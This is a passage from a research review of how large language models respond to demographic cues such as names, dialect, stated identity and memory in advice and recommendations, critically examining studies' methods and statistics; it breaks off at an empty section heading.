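A stored memory can turn a passing remark into a lasting identity cue. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, cites OpenAI's explanation that the assistant always considers saved memories in future responses unless the user deletes them. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), assistants often put all their memories into the prompt as a flat list, whether or not they are relevant. A name saved while a user was writing a letter could therefore still be in the prompt months later when they ask for a soup recipe.

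Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, found that irrelevant memories often interfere with a model's understanding of a request. They fixed 80% of the bad cases they had collected from a large commercial assistant by having the model reason about which memories matter before it answers. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models user profiles as memories and found that the models' supportive recommendations differed with the user's demographics.

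Recent models also add details that users never gave. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a person and asked them to do things like suggest a birthday gift, plan a weekend or describe the person's home. A separate model judged whether the facts supported each claim about the person. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims lacked adequate support. The figure was 38.5% for GPT-5.5 and 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

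About 10% of all claims were stereotypes, while 31% were invented. The share of invented claims ranged from 27% for concrete requests, such as choosing a gift, to 59% for imaginative ones, such as describing a home, for which three facts provide too little information. An odd recommendation from an assistant with memory may therefore come from an invented detail rather than from an association with the user's group.

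Models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them, with a correlation of −0.60, although 12 models are too few to make this certain. Each model's own checks were still moderately good at identifying which of its claims lacked support.

None of these memory studies isolates the effect of a remembered name. A researcher could do this by saving only "The user's name is Daisuke" in one account and "The user's name is James" in another, then asking for soup in a new conversation on each account. Repeating the test with several names from each country, and with an account that has no saved name, would show whether the effect Pawar and colleagues found with a system prompt also occurs in assistants with memory.

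## Whether different signals of the same group give the same result

Studies that signal a group through first names, dialect or a plain statement usually report any effect they find as an effect of race, gender or nationality. This assumes that the model responds to the group in the same way whichever signal the researcher picks. The university and neighbourhood recommendations already cast doubt on this, since a stated race changed them far more than a dialect did. A difference in strength alone would be manageable, because a weak signal and a strong one could still show the model favouring the same group.

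Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, tested whether different signals of the same group give similar results. A test has construct validity if it measures what its users say it measures, in this case a model's response to a demographic group. The researchers used two checks that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. The first is convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same thing agree. A typically Black name and the statement "User is Black" should therefore change a model's answers in similar ways. The second is discriminant validity, which means that measures of different things differ, so typically Black and typically White names should change the answers in different ways.

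### Four kinds of cue

Tonneau and colleagues wrote 14,440 questions asking for advice on health, salaries and the law, such as whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss. The models had to answer yes or no, or give a salary in dollars. The questions went to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B (a fully open model) and GPT-5.2, with four kinds of cue to the user's race or gender in a US context:

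- Names appeared in a line that imitated a chatbot's memory, such as "User name is Tyrone". They came from three lists of 200 names.
- For dialect, GPT-5 nano translated the questions into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked the translations. This cue signalled race only.
- Conversation histories were earlier exchanges between a chatbot and a real person from the group, taken from two datasets.
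- Statements used the same memory format as the names, as in "User is a Black male", with 23 different descriptions.

With every combination of question and cue, this came to 14.8 million prompts.

For each question, the researchers measured a cue's shift: the average answer with the cue minus the average answer without any cue. This gave each cue thousands of shifts, one per question, and they calculated how strongly the shifts from two cues correlated. The correlation could be perfect even if one cue caused much larger shifts than the other.

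| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two name lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Two sets of conversation histories, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and statements, same race | 0.84 |
| Conversation histories and other kinds of cue, same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue, same race | 0.49 |
| All pairs of different kinds of cue, same race | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

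Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the kind of cue affects the answers more than the group it signals does. Even for statements, which separated the races best, the correlation between the answers for Black and White users was 0.89.

The highest correlations are weak evidence that different cues produce the same effect of race. Results for Black and White names correlate at about 0.99, as do results for two lists of Black names, so most of the common shift probably comes from adding a name, regardless of the race it signals.

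Some of the correlation between name lists may also come from chance. Each question appeared only once without a cue, so its baseline was a single answer from GPT-5.2 and three from each of the other models, while each name list supplied 100 Black names per question. Suppose names have no effect and the true rate of yes answers to some question is 50%. Every name list will then show a shift of about +50 points if GPT-5.2's one baseline answer is no, and about −50 if it is yes. Over many such questions, the lists would correlate almost perfectly even though names had no effect.

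The researchers checked that the shifts varied enough across questions for the correlations to be meaningful, but a noisy baseline would also produce variation. They could have removed the problem by collecting two separate sets of baseline answers, one for each cue.

The low correlations are more informative. The results for conversation histories and names are both averaged over many prompts, so if neither had any real effect, their shared baseline would push their correlation towards 1. A value near 0.70 suggests that they change answers differently. Dialect is harder to judge because each question had only one translation, which adds noise. If neither dialect nor names had any effect, and a dialect answer were as noisy as a baseline answer, their correlation would be about 0.71. The observed 0.49 is lower, so dialect probably did have a distinct effect, but the translation noise makes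 it look more distinct than it was.

### When the cue reverses the conclusion

People who audit a model for bias usually want to know which group gets the better answers, and the result can depend on the cue. For each cue, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio above 1 favours Black users. In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The direction also reversed between cues for gender in eight of the nine combinations.

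Different cues for the same group can give opposite results. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, Black users were between 4.1% less likely and 2.4% more likely than White users to get a yes, depending on the cue. But many of the reversals involve tiny differences. Llama's ratio of Black to White salaries ranged from 0.994 to 1.015, so on a salary of $90,000 the gap ran from $540 in favour of White users to $1,350 in favour of Black users. With millions of prompts, even gaps this small can be statistically significant.

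The researchers also counted how often a study with only one cue would disagree with the most common conclusion across all cues, and found that it would in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. They describe this as getting the direction of the difference wrong. That overstates the result because they counted parity as a possible conclusion, alongside an advantage for either group, so a cue that shows no difference when most others show a small one also counts as an error.

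The most common conclusion, which serves as the reference, is not necessarily right. In two of the race comparisons, only three of the eight cues supported it. Three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison are name lists that behave almost identically, so names influence the result more than dialect, which is only one cue. This may partly explain why names rarely disagreed with the most common conclusion, while dialect did so in six of nine comparisons. The dialect comparison was also uneven, since the researchers had no White dialect and used the original questions instead.

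### What the model infers and what else the cue contains

Tonneau and colleagues propose two reasons why cues disagree. One is that a model may not recognise the group. They gave the models the same prompts again and asked each to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often the models answered Black when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
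|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Conversation history | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

For GPT-5.2, the most recognisable list of names includes Tyquan and Lakendra, and the least recognisable includes Jackson and Naomi. The two lists produced nearly identical shifts in the answers, whereas their effects should have differed clearly if inferred race were the main reason names changed the answers.

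The other reason is that adding a cue also changes the text's reading difficulty, length or tone. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, which measures reading difficulty from the length of words and sentences, averaged 6.1 for prompts without a cue. Conversation histories raised it by about five grades, while dialect lowered it by 0.7. Histories also made prompts several times longer and much more positive in tone.

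The researchers then estimated how each factor related to the answers, comparing only versions of the same question. Reading level was a significant predictor in all nine combinations of task and model, and inferred race in seven. GPT-5.2 recommended a salary $1,239 higher when it classified a user as Black rather than White, but only $238 higher when the cue was meant to signal a Black rather than a White user. This doesn't prove that the inference caused the increase, because statements trigger the inference almost every time and the $1,239 may partly reflect how models respond to statements.

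Wording can affect a model's answers even when the model does not infer that the speaker is Black. OLMo never classified a dialect speaker as Black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of either other model, with ratios of 1.04 for health, 1.08 for law and 0.92 for salaries.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the topic of a conversation predicted advice better than demographics did. Topic also generally mattered more than emotion or politeness. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budget travel or looking for a job.

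A topic can also create a difference between groups without the model recognising either group. Younger users talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. When Neplenbroek and colleagues accounted for topic, the typical influence of demographic attributes in their statistical models fell by about 14%, so topic explains some of the group differences but far from all.

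Conversation topic didn't determine the advice either. In one dataset, Gemma's average salary recommendations for two users from the same group differed by $1,494 if the users had discussed the same broad topic and by $1,678 if they hadn't. Belonging to different groups added only $3 to $14.

### Similar answers, different conclusions about groups

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96, but they correlated the answers themselves, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated changes from the baseline. A model will recommend a higher salary for a software engineer than for a receptionist whatever cue the prompt contains. The answers would therefore correlate strongly even if one cue lowered the recommended salary for every woman by $2,000 and another had no effect.

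Their comparisons between groups are more informative. They tested seven models on medical claims, moral disputes, political writing and several kinds of advice. The cues were a name or a statement, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, and conversations written by real people or generated by a language model. Each cue could produce a significant difference between groups in 24 cases, one for each combination of eight tasks and three attributes (age, gender and race).

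Names in the system prompt produced differences in one case, statements in the user's message in 20, and real conversations, which the researchers consider the most realistic cue, in nine. Another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine cases. The counts may exaggerate some of these contrasts, since a difference just short of the significance threshold counts as no difference. The "non-binary" names were also names that both men and women use, which gives a model little reason to infer that someone is non-binary.

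When the prompt stated the user's age, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users and told them to seek medical attention over ten percentage points more often. The other cues didn't produce this pattern. The models may have failed to infer age from those cues, so a researcher who used only names might mistakenly conclude that they ignore age.

The researchers suggest that a model treats a statement in the user's message as a request to use the information. If so, statements measure how a model responds when a user appears to want a tailored answer, and they may overestimate how much it tailors its answers when a user says nothing about age.

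### Nationality and age in recommendations

None of these three studies asked for films, songs or other items. No published study appears to compare names, dialects or languages, and statements as signals of nationality in item recommendations, or to compare stated and implicit signals of age. The closest studies each cover part of the question.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models*, had versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rank news stories and jobs for users with a browsing or work history. They signalled gender, race or continent with either a first name or a label. Names and labels produced similar levels of unfairness for continents, but names produced levels two to four times higher for gender and race. The later studies found the reverse for advice, but the models and tasks differ too much to tell why.

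Their score also can't show whether two cues favour the same group, because it measures how far each group's ranking accuracy is from the average across groups, regardless of direction. If one cue gives an accuracy of 0.50 for men and 0.46 for women, and another gives the reverse, the score is 0.02 for both cues.

Xu and colleagues looked at the topics of the news stories that models recommended for two implicit cues, names and university email domains. The models ranked political news higher with either African cue and favoured sport with either American one. Two different signals of a continent can therefore shift recommendations in roughly the same direction, although continents are much broader than nationalities.

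Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, tested several ways of stating a user's age. They gave Llama 3 8B a user's film history and compared its ten recommendations for a younger and an older version of the same user. The difference, measured on the same scale as PromptShift's Drift score, was 0.620 for people "in their 20s" and "in their 50s", 0.524 for "a young adult" and "an older adult", and 0.469 for "a 25-year-old" and "a 55-year-old".

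These pairs describe nearly the same age contrast, so the phrasing alone changed the apparent effect by up to a third. But the scores don't show which films changed, and the researchers deliberately left out names and other implicit cues. Gan and Dong also tested age in film recommendations, but they used only one form of statement.

*Obscured but Not Erased* (Pelosio, Batra and colleagues, 2025) compared signals of nationality outside recommendations, using questions such as which of two families' homes is hard to sell because it smells. The questions didn't give enough information to tell, so the correct answer was "unknown". Replacing "Indian" and "Iraqi" with names such as Santhosh and Hussein reduced GPT-4o's error rate to 68% of what it had been with stated nationalities, and GPT-4o mini's to 76%. The remaining errors don't necessarily come from the same associations, since a model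 can also guess between two names.

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) illustrates the opposite pattern for personal characteristics. In its example, which signals age by mentioning wrinkles, Llama 3.1 8B chose the stereotyped answer even when the text contradicted it.

The language of a prompt can also signal a country. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared questions in a local language with English questions that stated the cultural context. The models' answers to the English questions were more stereotypical. Adding a single word from the culture to the local-language questions greatly reduced the gap in correct answers. A film test that states "the user is Korean" in English might therefore show stronger stereotypes than a Korean user would encounter when writing in Korean.

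### How far the findings apply to tastes

The weak separation between groups in advice may not carry over to recommendations. A physician reviewed the symptoms in the health questions to make sure the right advice did not depend on the user's demographics. A good model should therefore give Black and White users the same answers, so a correlation of 0.98 between the two groups' answers could reflect appropriate behaviour rather than a fault in the cues.

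Film audiences differ between countries, so a user's nationality is useful information for recommending films. When Andre and colleagues told a model that the user was Japanese, most of the Western films disappeared from the list. An effect that large is less likely than a 1% difference in salary advice to reverse when the cue changes. Existing evidence from recommendations, such as GPT-4o's neighbourhood lists for Black users, also suggests that different cues change the strength of an effect more than its direction.

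The extra information in a cue could be a bigger problem for recommendations than for advice. One of the conversation histories that Tonneau and colleagues used to signal a Black man begins with a question about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power. The question should not affect advice about whether he needs a doctor, but it reasonably suggests that he might enjoy a film about cars. A researcher who attributed the resulting recommendations to his race would be mistaking the effect of his interest in cars for an effect of race.

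### Using several cues and checking each one

Weeber et al. and Tonneau et al. both advise researchers to test several cues. Tonneau et al. also recommend reporting results separately for each cue, with the range across cues rather than a single average. Before the main test, they recommend checking how strongly each cue leads the model to infer the group, how it changes the language of the prompt, and what else it suggests about the person, such as social class.

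Stating an identity changes little else in the prompt, but few users describe themselves that way. A real conversation is more natural, but it also brings in a topic, a tone and a writing style. Using several cues doesn't remove these complications. If every cue also suggested the same social class, the results could agree because of class rather than nationality, age or gender.

When cues for the same group give different results, some of them may measure the model's response to that group badly, or the model may have no single response to measure. Tonneau and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and suggest treating apparent race effects as responses to particular names, dialects or phrases. Even then, a film test that uses only one cue could support a narrower claim. If adding "the user is Korean" reliably makes the model recommend more Korean films, the model associates those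 films with that statement, whether or not it would recommend them to someone called Ji-woo.

To make the broader claim about Korean users, a researcher could run the same film request with a stated nationality, with several Korean names and in Korean. Each version would need its own baseline, such as a request with an unrelated name or in another language. She could then compare the share of Korean films on each list and, in a separate conversation, ask the model to guess the user's nationality from each cue. If a name adds no Korean films and the model doesn't identify it as Korean, the result isn't evidence that the model lacks an association between Koreans and Korean films.

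## What models recommend when no identity is given

A group's associations can seem weak because the model already recommends those items by default. The film lists that Andre and colleagues collected without specifying an identity were 91.3% Western, for example, so adding "American" to the prompt could raise that share by at most 8.7 percentage points. The default also matters because many people ask for a song or a film without describing themselves.

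### Singers, universities and weekend trips

In *Musical Ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2024) asked ChatGPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, to name the top 100 singers, bands, solo musicians, instrumentalists and composers, and then to give each performer's country. Kruspe prompted ChatGPT in English, Spanish and Chinese, and Mixtral in English and French, three times in each language.

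Both models named mostly Western performers, especially Americans, and almost nobody from Asia or Africa. The imbalance was greatest for bands and singers. Spanish prompts produced slightly more performers from Spain and South America, and Chinese prompts slightly more from China, but the language made little difference overall. Kruspe presents the results as shaded world maps without totals, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. Asking for a top 100 is also asking who is famous, and Kruspe accepts that users may expect the answers the models gave.

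In a second experiment, the models rated each country's music for agreeableness, success, creativity, global influence, tradition and complexity. Western countries again scored highest, South America came in the middle, and Asia and Africa scored much lower. The exception was tradition, where India, for example, rated higher. A low score for global influence may be accurate, but the same can't be said of agreeableness. The maps don't show how low the scores were, because Kruspe rescaled each set of ratings by its average and spread. After rescaling, ratings of 7.0, 7.2 and 7.4 for three countries look the same as ratings of 1, 5 and 9.

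In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) give figures for a wider range of items. They asked three models 2,070 questions on ten topics, with each question in a new chat. The questions reflected interests such as saving money or protecting the environment, but the prompts didn't describe the user. The table shows the ratio of American to European items among the top five suggestions, converted from the study's logarithms.

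| Topic | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 11.7 | 8.6 | 13.2 |
| Hotel chains | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Running shoes | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Weekend cities | 47.5 | 5.5 | 0.4 |

The largest ratios are probably exaggerated, because the researchers dropped any item that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers on a topic. A European city that appeared in ten of the 207 answers would count as zero.

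The models favoured American universities more than rankings would suggest. The top ten of the 2025 QS ranking contains five European universities, four American and one Asian, while the models' top tens were mostly American. Rienecker and colleagues also compared the models' choices of weekend cities with the cities that receive the most international visitors, but this comparison is less convincing because a good weekend trip depends on where you live. Gemini's most frequent suggestion was Asheville, North Carolina, which is far from Sweden, where the researchers were working. The model may have assumed an American user rather than preferred American cities. *LUCid* (2026) reports the same pattern with other questions whose answers depend on location. Most answers assumed a Western setting, and the models didn't ask where the user was.

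### Models compared with people

Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave 30 tasks to six models, 100 times each, and to 100 American crowdworkers. One task was to write a paragraph about a country that had achieved a lot of success in recent years. Depending on the model, 57% to 100% of the paragraphs were about Asian countries. Of the crowdworkers, 47% chose an Asian country, 21% a North American one and 8% an African one. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that ever chose an African country.

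The swimmers task gave the opposite result for Asia. When asked for ten famous Olympic swimmers and their countries, people named Asian swimmers 28% of the time, more often than any model did. The models favoured North America even more when the researchers stopped asking for countries, so a small change in the requested format can change the models' default answers.

The researchers also asked which language a native Spanish speaker should learn next. Most people (56%) chose English, but no model ever suggested it. The GPT models favoured French and the others Portuguese. This prompt isn't fully neutral, since it states the user's native language. It was also in English, so a model could reasonably assume that the user already knew English. The models' answers may therefore be better advice than people's.

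For a road-trip playlist, the models chose older songs than people did. This default might suit some age groups better than others, although the study didn't test that. The crowdworkers all lived in the United States, so their answers aren't a neutral standard either. The 100 people gave more varied answers than one model asked 100 times. That difference is unsurprising, but everyone who uses the model gets its narrow range of answers.

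The default isn't always American. With no name in the prompt, the models in the first-name study leaned towards Japanese and Indian items. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose between pieces of advice that reflected different regions' values. All 17 chose the Nordic option most often, on average 20.2% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors that models wrote with and without a named culture. The default metaphors for time and death were closer to the American ones than to those of some other cultures, but the default metaphors for success were sometimes closer to another country's.

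### The user a model assumes

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions without demographic information, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and asked for the writer's likely gender, race, social class, location and education. They counted any guess as a mistake. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most guesses were male, White, well-off, urban and highly educated.

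The prompt told the models to work out these attributes, so the guesses don't show that a model makes the same assumptions when someone simply asks about cruises. Adding an instruction to abstain eliminated almost all guesses about gender and race.

Panda and colleagues also tested whether the guesses matched the models' ordinary answers. For three models, they compared the neutral answer with one written for a man and one written for a woman. They report that the neutral answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 Mini guessed male, for example, the average distance was 0.93 to the male version and 0.96 to the female version. These distances are puzzling because, on the usual cosine scale, a distance near 1 means that two texts are almost unrelated, which is unlikely for two answers to the same question. If the values are similarities, the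 result is the reverse of what the researchers report.

A model's answers to direct questions can also differ from its defaults. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), eight models gave an average male share of 44% when asked directly about 22 roles, but 66% when they had to fill in the gender themselves. For cooks, the share rose from 16% to 79%.

Schäfer and colleagues compared real people's ratings with those GPT-4o and Claude gave when the prompt included no demographic description. One neutral prompt didn't mention a rater, and another described "a person of any gender, any race, any age". The two prompts gave similar results.

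On a five-point scale, the models' offensiveness ratings were 0.19 to 0.22 points further from Black raters' than from White raters'. For politeness, the difference was 0.14 to 0.15 points. The gap in offensiveness ratings also grew with the rater's age, by about 0.01 points per year, or 0.4 points over 40 years. Gender made no significant difference. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the models have no single default persona, and the demographic differences explain little of the variation in how well the models' ratings match people's.

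GPT-4o's politeness ratings were closer to White raters' when the prompt gave no identity, but describing a White person changed them by an average of 0.25 points, the same as describing a Black person. A neutral prompt can therefore match one group's real judgements better than another's even if a test that only compares prompts shows no difference between the groups.

### Whose posts get selected

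*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) examines the people who wrote the items, whereas the studies so far concern the user or the country an item comes from. It uses 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 survey panel members who had reported nine attributes, including age, gender and race. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose ten posts from every set of 100. No prompt described a reader, so all the demographic results are about the people who wrote the posts.

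In the basic version, the models received only the text of the posts. With the instruction "Rank these posts", the share of posts about news and social concerns was 27.6 percentage points higher among the selected posts than among the rest. The models also tended to select posts that were longer, more negative and more opinionated.

These preferences affected whose posts the models selected. The share of authors aged 65 and above was 3.5 percentage points higher among the selected posts than among the rest, and the share aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower. Black authors' share was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower, depending on the model. Black authors make up 8.6% of the panel, so if every author supplied the same number of posts, the models selected about 17% to 28% fewer posts by Black authors than a proportional selection would include.

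A preference for news can favour older authors even when the model is not given their ages. News and social concerns account for 34.7% of all posts, so a gap of 27.6 points means the models selected about 17.2% of those posts and 6.2% of the others. These topics make up 48.7% of posts by authors aged 65 and above, but only 15.3% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. At those rates, topic alone would lead a model to select about 12% of the older group's posts and 8% of the younger group's.

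The difference between men and women also depended on the instruction. It averaged close to zero when the researchers asked for posts that would be popular, but when they asked for posts that would provoke thought or debate, men's share was 11.5 points higher among the selected posts than among the rest. GPT-4o mini switched from favouring women by 6.6 points to favouring men by 7.3.

### How much the content explains

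Pagan and colleagues then tested how much of the demographic differences the posts' content could explain. They first estimated how an author's attributes related to selection within each set of 100 posts, then repeated the estimate while controlling for topic, length, tone and similar features. The second estimate shows, in effect, whether a model still favours older authors when their posts resemble everyone else's.

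Before the adjustment, 78 links between an attribute and selection were significant, counting each model separately. The adjustment shrank the median link by 32.8%. Afterwards, 25 of the 78 were no longer significant, and three changed direction. All three models selected Black authors significantly less often before the adjustment, but only Claude did afterwards. The preference for authors aged 65 and above remained significant for all three.

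The differences that remain don't prove that the models recognised the authors' identities, because the researchers sorted posts into only 18 topics, and two posts about news can differ in many ways that the researchers' measures don't capture. In a separate test, they asked the models to infer demographics from single posts. GPT-4o mini and Gemini mostly refused. Claude correctly identified 96% of White authors but only 17% of Black authors, and its overall accuracy of 79% was no better than always answering "White". Still, information in a text may affect a model's recommendations even if the model can't state that information when prompted.

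### Why naming the authors' groups changed little

When the researchers also gave the models follower counts, likes and reposts, the existing gaps generally widened, because the models favoured posts that had already received attention. Most groups' shares changed little when the researchers then added all nine attributes of each post's author, including race, age and gender.

By that point, the models could already use the text and the engagement figures to choose posts, and the instruction gave them no reason to prefer posts by people of a particular race. The researchers didn't test the text and demographics without the engagement figures, so the effect of demographics might be larger in that case. The effect also varied with the instruction. When the researchers asked for informative posts, adding demographics changed the groups' shares slightly more than adding engagement figures had.

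This is consistent with the large changes in neighbourhood recommendations when users said they were Black. Those users were describing themselves, so the label could indicate what they wanted. An author's race is weak evidence of what a reader would like when the prompt doesn't describe the reader.

Favouring a group's items is different from associating them with readers in that group. Suppose older authors write 18% of the available posts but 22% of the selected ones, whether the prompt describes the reader as 20 years old, as 70 or not at all. The model favours older authors but doesn't associate their posts with readers of any age. A score that subtracts the neutral result would miss this preference. Now suppose their share of the selected posts is 18% for an undescribed reader, 10% for a 20-year-old and 30% for a 70-year-old. The model doesn't favour older authors by default, but it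 strongly associates their posts with older readers, which a neutral prompt alone can't reveal.

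## Asking for the group instead of the item, and reading the model's activations

A recommendation list is hard to interpret partly because the model has many items to choose from. Researchers can reverse the request by showing the model what someone did and asking which group the person belongs to. They can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, which may contain information that doesn't appear in the answer.

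### From behaviour back to country

Pandey and colleagues call the reversed request inverse socio-demographic prompting. In probability theory, both directions give the same association:

P(item | group) / P(item) = P(group | item) / P(group)

If Koreans are five times as likely as people in general to watch a film, then someone who has watched it is five times as likely as people in general to be Korean. A language model's answers about who watches the film and who is Korean need not be consistent in this way.

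The data came from *Reading between the Lines* (Saha, Pandey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 57 English reviews of Ethiopian, Indian and American books to 8 readers from India, 22 from Mexico and 20 from the United States. The readers highlighted whatever they did not understand. In an early pilot, the researchers had asked only for things that were unfamiliar because of the reader's culture, but participants struggled to generalise about their own culture. In the main study, GPT-4o then sorted the highlighted passages into cultural and non-cultural.

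Pandey and colleagues also used language models to simulate readers. They gave GPT-4o and three small open models (Aya-23, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) a review and a short description of a reader, such as a well-educated fiction lover from urban India, and asked each model to list the passages that might puzzle that person. They then gave the same four models sets of passages chosen by real or simulated readers, without the reader's country, and asked them to rank India, Mexico and the United States by how unfamiliar the passages would be there. They repeated each ranking five times with the countries in random order.

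The score is the mean reciprocal rank. A ranking earns 1 if the true country comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/3 if it comes third, and the score is the average over all rankings. A model that puts the true country first in six cases out of ten, second in three and third in one scores (6 + 3/2 + 1/3) / 10 = 0.78. Random ranking puts it in each position a third of the time, so the baseline is

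(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 11/18 = 0.61

The lowest possible score is 0.33, so 0.61 is much less impressive than it looks.

### Real and simulated readers

Pandey and colleagues expected all the models to do better with simulated passages, because models trained on similar text should share stereotypes. But when the passages came from a single review, GPT-4o ranked the countries better from real passages than from simulated ones, including those it had simulated itself, whether the researchers pooled all the readers from a country or took one reader at a time. The other three models mostly did better with simulated passages. When the researchers pooled everything one reader had highlighted across all the reviews, every model scored close to 0.61.

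The researchers suggest that GPT-4o has learned more about how readers actually behave, while the smaller models have learned stereotypes, perhaps from training text written by GPT models. The evidence is weak. Testing this claim requires comparing the same model's results on real and simulated passages, but the published significance tests compare different models on the same passages. When the researchers pooled real readers by country, none of the six differences between models was significant. GPT-4o also helped decide which real passages counted as cultural, which may have made those passages easier for it.

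The poor results for individuals may reflect the readers as much as the models. Readers from the same country agreed only weakly about which reviews were hard, and a model cannot reliably infer a reader's country from behaviour that barely depends on it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Saha and colleagues report 0.27 for Mexico and 0.20 for India. Americans agreed more with Indians and Mexicans than with one another.

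The random baseline is also too low for individuals, because the groups differ in size. If all 50 readers count equally, a program that always ranks Mexico first, the United States second and India third would score 0.44 + 0.40/2 + 0.16/3 = 0.69 without using the passages.

### Why three countries are easier to interpret than a list

With three possible answers, the chance level is easy to calculate, and every model gets the same passages. A list of 20 films can omit a Korean film because the model doesn't associate it with Koreans, because the film is obscure or because of its position in the catalogue. There are fewer possible explanations for how a model ranks three countries. But a model with no association still has to guess which country to put first. Pandey and colleagues shuffled the countries but did not paraphrase the question. They regard the reversed test as a complement to the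 usual one.

Whether a reader understands a passage also doesn't show what they like. A reader can know what a home run is and dislike baseball, or love a Korean series and miss many of its references. The model can solve the task from an item's origin alone. For example, the FDA is an American agency, so a reader who doesn't recognise the name is probably not American. Origin would be a poor guide to film audiences, since many Americans watch Japanese films.

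Purchases are closer to preferences. Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Wears Prada*, gave five models the Amazon purchase histories of 1,781 women and 1,668 men in the United States and asked for each buyer's gender. The models had F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.70. An F1 score combines the share of a model's guesses that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Luca and colleagues call this moderate accuracy but don't explain how they averaged the score over the two genders. For women alone, answering "female" every time would give an F1 score of 0.68.

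Women in the data bought vehicle lift kits and DVD players more often than men, but all the models associated these products with men. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered the F1 score by only 0.008 on average. However, the average purchase history contained 272 items, so a model may have guessed "male" because of other items that lift kit buyers had bought.

### What a linear probe reads

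As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long series of numbers, called activations, for every fragment of the text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on these numbers. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The probe might predict "woman" if the score is above zero and "man" otherwise. The researcher finds the weights from examples with known answers, then applies the probe to new text, without changing the language model.

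Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, probed four open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. In their training prompts, users stated their gender, race and class and also mentioned somebody different, such as a rich neighbour, so the probe had to distinguish the user's attributes from those of other people in the text.

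The researchers then applied the probes to users who gave only a name, a job or a taste. The probe for Magistral, the largest model, correctly ranked pairs of one typically female and one typically male first name 98.9% of the time. For occupations, the probes' gender scores closely followed the real share of women in each job, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models.

The results for tastes are the most relevant to recommendations. In an earlier survey, 398 Americans rated 59 items, including opera, rap, steak and salad, on scales of gender, race and class. The activations of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, put pairs of items in the same order as the survey respondents did about 80% of the time for gender and race and 68% of the time for class, where chance is 50%. So these models associate items with groups even when nobody asks for a recommendation, at least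 as measured against Americans' ratings.

A probe can also find information that is missing from a model's answers. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, wrote conversations in which users never stated their identity but mentioned things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup. When these users asked the models about their own race, gender, age or class, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Yet a probe on Gemma 2 9B predicted "Asian" after 98.8% of the conversations with stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% of those with neutral items. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

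To take these readings, the researchers first inserted a sentence beginning "I think the race of this user is", which prompts the model to guess. The probe therefore shows what the model computes when it is asked for a race, and may not show what it computes when the user just wants a recipe. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti avoided this problem by reading the activations at the end of the user's own message.

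### What steering adds

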